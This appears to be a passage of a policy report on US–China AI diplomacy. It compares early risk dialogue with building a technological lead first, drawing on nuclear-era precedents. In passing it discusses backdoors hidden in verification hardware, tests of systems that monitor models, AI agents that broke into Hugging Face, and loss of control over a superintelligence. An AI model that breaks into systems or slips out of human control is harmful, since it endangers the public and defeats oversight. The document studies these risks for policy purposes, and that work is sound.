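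VOA did not find the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, after Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, the three presidents did issue a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They only had to reaffirm an old sentence, whereas a new rule on military AI would have needed drafting, and the Lima sentence took over a year. The lack of a text therefore does not prove that Bessent was wrong, and Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account. But the claim that China accepted a rule for military decisions rests on what American officials have said, and Chinese commanders have no published text setting out what the rule requires.

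Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, whom VOA interviewed, thinks this vagueness is dangerous. The Chinese military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents, and without defined limits, officers under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendation. The American military is moving in the same direction. In September, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

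It is doubtful whether the exchange due by November took place as a formal session. Reports of the Shenzhen summit describe AI coming up in conversation between the leaders, but mention no separate AI delegations, agenda or summary of results. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised "next exchange" as the leaders' own meeting, in which case both governments kept the promise. Officials may also have met without publicity, or Chinese-language media may have reported a session that English-language media missed.

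The silence about the AI dialogue is more telling because China did announce a trade meeting that came out of the same summits. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and China's Commerce Ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments also agreed on the AI dialogue in May. One would expect them to announce its first session too, especially as specialists had told VOA that even a basic exchange of information about recent incidents would count as success.

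The incident channel was also unfinished and is most safely described as a commitment to build one. Nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent was still talking about setting it up, and neither government has announced who would answer a call or what would prompt one.

### What moved the two governments

The talks began because American officials foresaw dangers from AI. They approached Beijing in 2023, and Xi and Wang authorised a response. Sullivan believes that both men were convinced in principle but saw the matter as a long-term process and felt much less urgency than the Americans. This foresight led to the Geneva meeting and the sentence agreed in Lima, but it was not enough to keep the talks going after the US president changed.

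The leaders agreed in May to resume government talks, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The AI incidents of 2026 therefore came too late to have caused the revival, although they are a popular explanation for it. Mythos came before May, and its capabilities frightened officials. In the atomic comparison, it was closer to a successful test than to Hiroshima. Sullivan said at the time that everything had changed "in the past few weeks", and he thought that China's sense of urgency had grown as well. Remler reported that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

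The incidents probably affected what the governments agreed in September. In May the White House had only wanted to "open up a conversation" about a channel. By September American officials were proposing alerts for incidents that threatened national security, and incidents of that kind had occurred since May. This is an inference from the timing, since neither government has published a record of the negotiations. Trump and Xi also wanted summit results that required little of them, and an AI dialogue fitted well in a package with tariff cuts and pandas.

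What the early talks contributed to the later ones is less clear. They left the idea of an emergency channel and a sentence on nuclear weapons that Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement extends to other military decisions, but few experienced negotiators. The US lead passed from technology officials in 2024 to the Treasury in 2026, and the Chinese lead passed from diplomats to the vice-premier in charge of trade talks. Manuel expected early talks to help officials get to know one another, but most of the Americans who had done so were out of government when their experience might have been useful. Wang Yi, who was involved at both Woodside and Shenzhen, is the main exception on the Chinese side.

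Early engagement at least required the United States to give up little. It tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks had not deprived it of that leverage. The dispute over chips dominated the Geneva meeting but did not stop the leaders from discussing AI in 2026. Beijing had become more willing to treat the two subjects separately, and fear of the technology explains that change better than the passage of two years.

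### Binding limits

None of these meetings tested whether China would accept a binding limit on AI, because neither government is known to have proposed one. At Geneva the Americans brought up the risks of AI, and in 2026 they offered an exchange of views and a way to send warnings. Trump wanted to leave AI development where it was, and Kratsios ruled out anything resembling international control. Three years of modest results therefore do not prove that Beijing refuses restraint, just as the silence of 1944 does not show how Stalin would have answered an offer.

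The existing agreements give little evidence of how either government would behave under a more demanding one. Exchanging views requires no sacrifice, and both armed forces could honour the nuclear sentence without giving up any system they are known to want. Nobody outside those forces can check whether they comply. A limit on training runs or on models' abilities would require companies to forgo something valuable and inspectors to verify that they had. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

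The dialogue is too new to confirm or refute his forecast. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years, ending in narrow confidence-building measures rather than an arms-control treaty. Both governments would first need institutions that can evaluate models, define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. On that timetable, the absence of limits in late 2026 does not indicate whether the talks will succeed.

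## Scientific exchange or risk dialogue as the subject of early talks

The 2026 dialogue commits Washington and Beijing to exchange views on risks and to warn each other about incidents. Bohr wanted much broader talks with Moscow. He, Bush and Conant hoped that scientific openness would make it impossible for any country to arm in secret. The alternative is to discuss only dangers that both countries fear and share nothing that would improve the rival's weapons or AI.

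### Openness as a safeguard

Bohr believed that nobody could control atomic energy effectively without an "open world". Oppenheimer, whose lectures on Bohr appeared in The New York Review of Books in 1964, said Bohr made this requirement absolute. People could keep their privacy, but anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to everyone.

The safeguard depends on a large project being hard to hide among people who normally talk to one another. A bomb required ore, factories and many physicists. If physicists publish their results and visit one another's laboratories, their colleagues abroad will notice when a group of them goes quiet. Something like this happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. In an open world, another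 government could have asked for an explanation and sent someone to look. Bush and Conant wanted an international office whose staff could enter military establishments as well as laboratories, but expected great resistance. A government that knew others would notice a secret programme would have less reason to start one or to fear that its rival already had.

The weakness of this plan is that a closed state has to concede the most. The United States would have given up technical secrets, many of which Soviet spies were already taking. Stalin would have had to let foreigners see his labour camps, his country's poverty and the condition of his army. In 1948 Bohr wrote to Secretary of State George Marshall that the value of letting people compare living conditions across all countries hardly needed explaining. Stalin would have seen such comparisons as a threat to his rule.

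Bohr knew that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, but he hoped that early consultation might change the character of Soviet policy. This made the plan circular, because the agreement would be safe only if the Soviet Union opened up, and the agreement was supposed to bring about that openness. Washington was not ready for so much openness either. Bohr hoped Marshall would tell the United Nations in 1948 that the United States was prepared to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not make that offer.

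With AI, openness would also require a great deal from American companies, which keep more of their best models private than Chinese companies do. Scientific contact would reveal less than Bohr expected it to in atomic physics, because a company can train a secret model in a data centre that serves ordinary customers, without its researchers disappearing to a remote laboratory.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China already work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have none. Neither government has learned from this contact what the other country's unreleased models can do. Scientific exchange can also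 speed up the race. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers everywhere benefited.

### Risk talks in the Cold War

The Pugwash meetings drew on some of Bohr's faith in scientists but had a narrower agenda. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers. They attended as individuals, but the Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel. This requirement made them less independent than their American colleagues but also more useful as a channel to Moscow.

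At a Pugwash meeting in London in 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany the boxes, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. In 1964 two American scientists argued at a Pugwash meeting in India that missile defences would push both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin still defended such systems three years later, but in 1972 Moscow agreed to limit them. Pugwash probably helped familiarise Soviet scientists with the argument. But American officials were also making it, and the Soviet Union wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed.

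In the early 1960s, the United States also shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on his study, say this one was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

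In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share the locks with China because officials feared revealing too much about American weapons. By then engineers were building the locks deep into the warheads, so it was difficult to explain the locks without explaining part of the warheads. The same concern kept Washington from giving the locks to Pakistan after 2001, although the United States helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable Pakistan's weapons.

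Ding argues that a technology's complexity affects whether rivals can share it. An expert can describe a simple device in a conversation, but sharing a complicated one requires close work between people who have come to trust each other. This fits what RAND found about the value of earlier contact. But there are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways. American relations with China were poor after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and China had far fewer weapons than the Soviet Union, so an accident there may have seemed less urgent.

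China did receive civilian help. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late in all these fields, was far behind the United States, and was "eager to learn". Such exchanges can look like technology transfer when relations worsen. A programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and ended within a few years amid accusations of Chinese spying.

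Talks between American and Chinese experts on nuclear security have outlasted official cooperation. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, as part of an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue that has been held several times since 2018.

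### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in existing Chinese and American documents on AI. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, government standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two co-authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

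They found the strongest agreement on fairly mild subjects. Both countries wanted AI systems to be reliable and users to know what they were dealing with. Both favoured consulting many groups about AI and using AI to improve safety. Agreement on dangerous abilities, evaluations and the security of AI systems was only moderate. On chemical and biological weapons, American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build one. A test run by a Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content that a model should not produce. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft.

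The study is now more useful for its method than as a guide to current policy. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from a Biden order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people tagged the passages, and they warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. They recommend that the governments discuss testing for dangerous abilities and keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Standards bodies could deal with the safety of ordinary commercial products.

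Sandia National Laboratories, whose engineers developed permissive action links, reviewed US and Chinese policies and the record of meetings between the two countries. Its April 2025 report concentrates on who should meet. It suggests an official dialogue on military AI, building on the nuclear statement made in Lima, and a summit with AI at the top of the agenda. It also suggests that Washington could turn to Britain and Japan if bilateral work proved impossible. The report cites a count of eight US–China AI dialogues outside formal government channels since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models. Most participants in such talks had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military, so Sandia wants more engineers and company researchers to take part. Sandia has an institutional interest in the idea, because it also recommends a role for its own monitoring centre.

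The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has compiled a glossary of AI terms, which Sandia considers particularly useful. The US and Chinese governments have promised to warn each other about incidents but have not published a definition of "incident". A glossary could help them agree on such terms, though it would not restrain anyone.

Bucknall and colleagues considered what rivals could safely tell each other. They asked whether cooperation might advance AI abilities in general, help the rival more than the leader, expose other national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software. They applied these questions to four kinds of work: ways of verifying claims about AI, written protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure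 and evaluations. They relied on expert judgement rather than measurement, and did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation.

### Sorting the topics

The table applies their questions to five topics that American and Chinese officials might discuss. The judgements about benefits and about alignment research as a whole are inferences from the rest of the evidence.

| Topic | Benefit to both countries | Help to a rival's capabilities | A form that gives away little |
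|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | High, since an AI agent can break into computers in either country | Very little | A common definition of an incident, and rules on what to report and to whom |
| Security of weights | High for dangerous models that developers keep private, none for open-weight ones | Little | Standards for what defences must achieve, without details of how they work |
| Verification | Very high if the countries want limits, modest otherwise | Little if it confirms only facts already declared | Openly developed ways of checking how much compute a developer used |
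| Evaluation methods | High, since each country could interpret the other's results | Considerable for dangerous abilities | Common software and ways of making tests reliable |
| Alignment research | High if both countries fear losing control of their models | Often considerable | Published methods and tests of systems that monitor models |

Evaluation measures a model without changing it, but the techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can also help developers improve their products. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it. American and Chinese experts could reduce these risks by comparing ways to make tests reliable, such as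 checking whether the questions appeared in a model's training data, while keeping their most sensitive questions and techniques to themselves.

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is even harder to separate from capability. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer. This can make a model both safer and more useful, so a company that improves the method may also improve its product. Much of this research is already public, and discussing published methods carries very little risk. Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could compare ways of testing the systems that supervise a model, without the risks of testing the model itself.

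Verification can reveal less than people fear. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Someone inspecting an AI developer could similarly confirm how much compute it had used on a model without learning how the model was designed. The inspector might still notice what security systems a data centre uses, and a country that helped design the verification equipment might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the equipment in the open and paying people who find flaws.

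### Protecting model weights

If Washington and Beijing wanted to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights of dangerous models, they would have some common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues found that several Chinese AI laboratories had contributed to a report noting the possibility of model theft as early as 2021. Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, later described ways to protect weights from internal leaks. A Chinese standards committee called on AI services to keep the computing environment where they train models separate from the one where customers use them. Biden's executive order required American developers to report how they protected the weights of certain powerful models, until Trump rescinded it.

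Officials could begin by agreeing on a result, for example that a well-funded criminal gang that has bribed one employee should not be able to copy the weights of a model above a certain level of danger. Each government would then write rules for its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues would call this *coordination*, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, as opposed to *collaboration*, in which they work together.

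Better security does not make a model more capable, so the standard would do little to advance AI. It would help a Chinese developer keep its own discoveries from competitors, but it would not pass on any American ones. The main danger is that American officials might explain exactly how OpenAI or Anthropic guards its weights, which would show Chinese intelligence officers what they had to get past. The two countries would therefore have to exchange requirements without describing their actual defences. International cryptography standards are a precedent, since they let countries agree on what secure equipment must do while building their own.

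Jointly built equipment would also carry the risk that Pakistani officials saw in American locks. Each country could avoid it by making its own hardware to the common standard. Checking compliance would be harder. Bucknall and colleagues suggest researching how an outsider could confirm that security is adequate without access to the weights, and compare this to inspecting nuclear material. Until somebody develops a reliable method, each government would have to take the other's word.

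Both governments might accept such a standard because it would do little to limit their own spying. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a capable state. The standard would have no effect on models whose developers publish the weights, as many Chinese companies do. The two countries would therefore soon have to discuss which models are too dangerous to publish, which is a more valuable subject than security measures but a much harder one for China.

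### Talk without limits

Governments can discuss risks for years without giving anything up. They can also cite the talks as evidence that they are acting responsibly while their companies keep building the systems the governments are worried about. Permissive action links are an awkward precedent because they made unauthorized use of nuclear weapons less likely but also made it easier for the United States to keep those weapons in allied countries.

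Bohr's plan was stronger on this point because it made concessions part of the conversation. He wrote in 1944 that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they discussed what each was prepared to concede. A government can attend a risk dialogue without revealing what it would concede. Unofficial talks have the same weakness. Sandia National Laboratories notes that they are non-binding and have no means of enforcement, and considers them most useful as preparation for official talks or as a stopgap when those break down.

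Advocates of risk dialogue can answer that limits require years of technical work. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country took measurements at the other's test site, which helped settle the dispute. This would have been much harder if they had started from nothing during a political crisis.

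The choice of topics therefore matters. RAND thinks it may be safest for Washington to avoid technical cooperation and discuss incident reporting and ways of managing risk. Discussing those topics would reveal little, but the two countries don't need to settle them before limiting AI development. Any limit would need verification, and Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the less risky things for rivals to share. A dialogue that excluded verification to protect American technology could run smoothly for years and still leave the two governments unable to check compliance with an agreement when they wanted one.

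Technical work on verification does not make governments want limits either. Unlike the scientists of 1988, American and Chinese experts have no signed treaty to work on, but they could choose a hypothetical limit, such as a ceiling on the compute used in a single training run, and test whether each country could check the other's compliance. Neither government would have to accept the ceiling in advance. If one of them refused even to let its experts work on the problem, the other would learn something about its intentions while giving up very little.

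## Securing a lead first or talking now

Experts can study how to verify a limit on AI before either government wants one, but a president still has to decide when to ask Beijing for a limit. Under the *lead-first strategy*, the United States would secure a large technological lead and then bargain from strength. Alternatively, it could start bargaining now, while its lead is small. Supporters of the two approaches mostly agree that very advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about what would make a rival accept limits and what might go wrong in the meantime.

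Much of this argument concerns *superintelligence* in its older sense of a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration uses the word as a name for AI as a whole.

### The case for a lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for securing a lead. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He warned that an authoritarian government could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. He thought China had a clear path to competing once its leaders understood the stakes, particularly if American laboratories remained easy to steal from.

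His best argument is about safety. If two countries are nearly level while AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, neither can stop to fix a fault without falling behind. A country with a year's lead can use some of that time for testing. A close race is therefore dangerous even for people who don't care which country wins.

Aschenbrenner's plan also ends in a bargain. He doubted that a treaty signed during the race would hold, because breaking it could bring a large advantage. He wanted Washington to make its offer once Beijing could see it would lose. The United States would then leave China alone and share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on its spread.

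Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would use its control of the chip supply to stay ahead in AI, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Each new supporter would further isolate the holdouts, until even a rival would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

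Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes institutions that could support such a coalition. An international agency would check how countries regulate their AI companies, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last of the project's five phases. The allies would have a great deal to withhold, because many of the steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But Beijing has rejected American chips it could have had, so the allies' bargaining power may be smaller than it looked in 2024.

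When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump described such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, AP reported. He did not say how large a lead would be enough or what he would do with it. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who would use the lead to get a deal, Trump seems to treat it as the goal. Anthropic took a similar line in a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, writing that America's task was largely to avoid squandering an advantage it already had.

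Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied transfers of nuclear safety technology, compares Anthropic's papers to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Bauschard (2026) makes a more specific objection in *The Race to What?*, questioning the step from better models to military power. He asks in which abilities a country would lead, by how much and for how long. Drones also need factories, minerals, engineers and supply lines, which a model's high test score does not provide. If AI became powerful enough to make these unimportant, he adds, it is unclear why its owners should expect to control it.

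### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and claim that they imply countries should not race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would do and care most about their own survival.

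If both are true, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited, since the alternative would be permanent American dominance. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei gave Beijing reason for alarm by writing of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Better secrecy would not remove the danger, because if China could no longer keep pace by stealing the research, it would have more reason to attack.

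*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Bauschard points out that Beijing could see what Americans consider a safety margin as a sign that China is running out of time to act.

Katzke and Futerman also use Aschenbrenner's safety argument against him. The sudden jump that would give the United States its advantage would leave engineers very little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people directing the system would have more power than American institutions could check. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the democracy the race was meant to protect.

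They then ask what kind of game the two countries are playing. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a *trust dilemma*, each prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these on an arbitrary scale:

| | China holds back | China races |
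|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose Washington thinks there is a chance *p* that Beijing will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to Washington on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even far from perfect verification could be good enough.

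The result depends heavily on giving a win over a rival who holds back a value of only 2. A supporter of the lead-first strategy would say it is worth much more. If it is worth 8, restraint is the better choice for Washington only if the chance that Beijing will also hold back is above 33 per cent. If it is worth 10, the same as mutual restraint, racing is at least as good as restraint however much Washington trusts Beijing. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely the winner is to start a war or lose control of the AI it builds.

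Katzke and Futerman admit that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In one of their examples, Washington is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If Washington holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues have since used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

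Katzke and Futerman's case is weakest in its confidence about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from civilian AI and to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that checking would be harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. It would also be harder if no separate project ever existed. Amodei says AI is already helping to build the next generation of AI at several companies, and those companies sell their models to the public.

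### What Amodei asks of China

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) can look like a change of sides. It argues for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, while taking care to check compliance. He says these steps need not happen strictly in order.

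Amodei's advice about China remains close to the lead-first strategy. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wants Washington to keep the chip controls and act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he believes such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so a wider lead would allow a longer slowdown.

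He does want agreements with Beijing, and he ranks them by difficulty. The easiest would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would have both countries test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body or limit how fast AI can improve itself. A general limit on the pace of development would be hardest, because the gain from cheating could be enormous. According to Kumari's summary, any agreement would need either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage.

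The essay therefore supports both strategies, though it goes further towards talks than he had before. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had presented cooperation in another essay that June mainly as an alliance of democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

Amodei also argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, a country can ask for restraint too early and put political effort into gaining time that nobody can use. This objection applies much less to early work on verification or incident warnings, because these take years to prepare.

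Amodei said in an interview that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. His own language may make that more likely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger. The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but concedes that the study was about the public and not the leaders who would negotiate.

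### Keeping anyone from winning

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, takes a position between the two. They want the United States to stay competitive in AI and secure its chip supply, but they advise against a crash programme to achieve superintelligence and dominate the world, because rivals would sabotage it. A government that saw a rival nearing a decisive advantage could hack the rival's systems or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres, and this prospect should discourage anyone from seeking such an advantage. They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

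Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect that rivals would intervene, but they think this threat can keep the peace, whereas Katzke and Futerman see it as a reason for a treaty. Deterrence needs less trust than a treaty, but each country has to see how far the other has got, know what would provoke an attack and be able to strike in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in April 2025 that their proposal for deterrence needed changes before it could meet the conditions it depends on.

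Even this strategy would benefit from early talks. A threat cannot deter a government that does not know which acts would trigger it, and without agreed signs of a bid for dominance, Chinese officials might mistake an ordinary American data centre for one.

### Promises that a stronger country cannot make

One obstacle to any such bargain is the *commitment problem*, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 as one reason why rational governments fight. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but no court can enforce that promise, and the country will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight, or to race, while it still has a chance.

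A serious objection to waiting for a lead is that Aschenbrenner's bargain requires Beijing to trust an overwhelmingly superior United States to keep leaving China alone. Beijing would have no way to enforce that. Chinese leaders might sign because they had no choice and then look for ways to cheat. The Baruch Plan, which left the main American concessions until last, had a similar weakness.

The commitment problem also threatens agreements made early. Suppose both countries accept equal limits now, and one then discovers a much cheaper way to train models. That country will want new terms, and its rival will have expected this when signing. An agreement is more likely to last if each country gains something at every stage and if neither could win a decisive advantage before the other noticed. The agreement could also slow the change in relative power, for example by limiting how fast AI systems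 improve their successors. Amodei considers such a limit one of the harder things to negotiate, but it would address the problem more directly than a ban on particular uses.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies whether talks happen now or later. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one country exposes the other, and if no form of inspection is acceptable to both, each may prefer an arms race to an agreement.

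Katzke and Futerman also draw on later work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about which technologies make this trade-off worst. Inspections must be more intrusive when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and they reveal more about everything else when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely. General-purpose AI has both problems, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence as long as nobody has built it. Companies could keep their largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military systems.

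Early talks have an advantage that does not depend on goodwill. As armed forces build AI into more of their systems, each inspection will expose more secrets, and separating two kinds of computing is cheaper before the data centres are built than afterwards.

Waiting could also help because engineers may find methods of checking that reveal less. In one proposal described by Belfield, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the chip's work. But someone has to fund the research in the meantime, and both governments have to trust the result.

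### How a race affects safety

In "Racing to the precipice", first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everybody is 1 minus the winner's care. The teams also have a level of *enmity*, from 0, where a team thinks losing to a rival is as good as winning, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

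The danger generally grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of care can be at most its lead divided by the enmity. If it takes more care than that, the follower will take less in order to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's level of care can be only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would let the leader raise its level of care to 0.6 and reduce the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

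The model therefore partly supports both strategies. Aschenbrenner wants to make the race safer by increasing the lead, but diplomacy could also make it safer by reducing how much each government fears the other's victory, even if the talks don't limit either side's AI models.

More surprisingly, information increases the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own skill, each chooses a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the leader's care level only matches its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to take less care, and uncertainty weakens that reason.

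The model leaves out agreements, and everyone in it is racing. In reality, information can also show that there is no race. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, although in 1942 Germany had decided against a large atomic programme. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready for use, after officials had feared for years that there were hundreds.

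The effect of talks depends on the kind of information the two sides exchange. If American and Chinese officials told each other only how capable their latest models were, they might learn that the race was closer than they had thought and press their companies to hurry. Evidence that the other country was holding back would have the opposite effect. Comparing methods for testing models is safer in this respect than comparing test scores.

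### Playing out the race

Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues examine *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game whose players represent governments and companies in a race to build more powerful AI. The study draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

In the games, countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these countries would feel justified because no treaty protected other countries' autonomy once one country had transformative AI. This gives some support for reaching an agreement before anyone wins. The agreement could be quite modest, limiting what the leader may do to other countries without requiring it to stop building AI. Players repeatedly made international agreements, but these often came under strain.

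The study did not directly compare the two strategies. That would require some groups to negotiate early and others to build a lead first, with everything else the same. Players also risk nothing real and may attack because it makes a more exciting game. The exercise suggests that a losing country might well consider an attack, but it can't show how often losing countries would carry one out.
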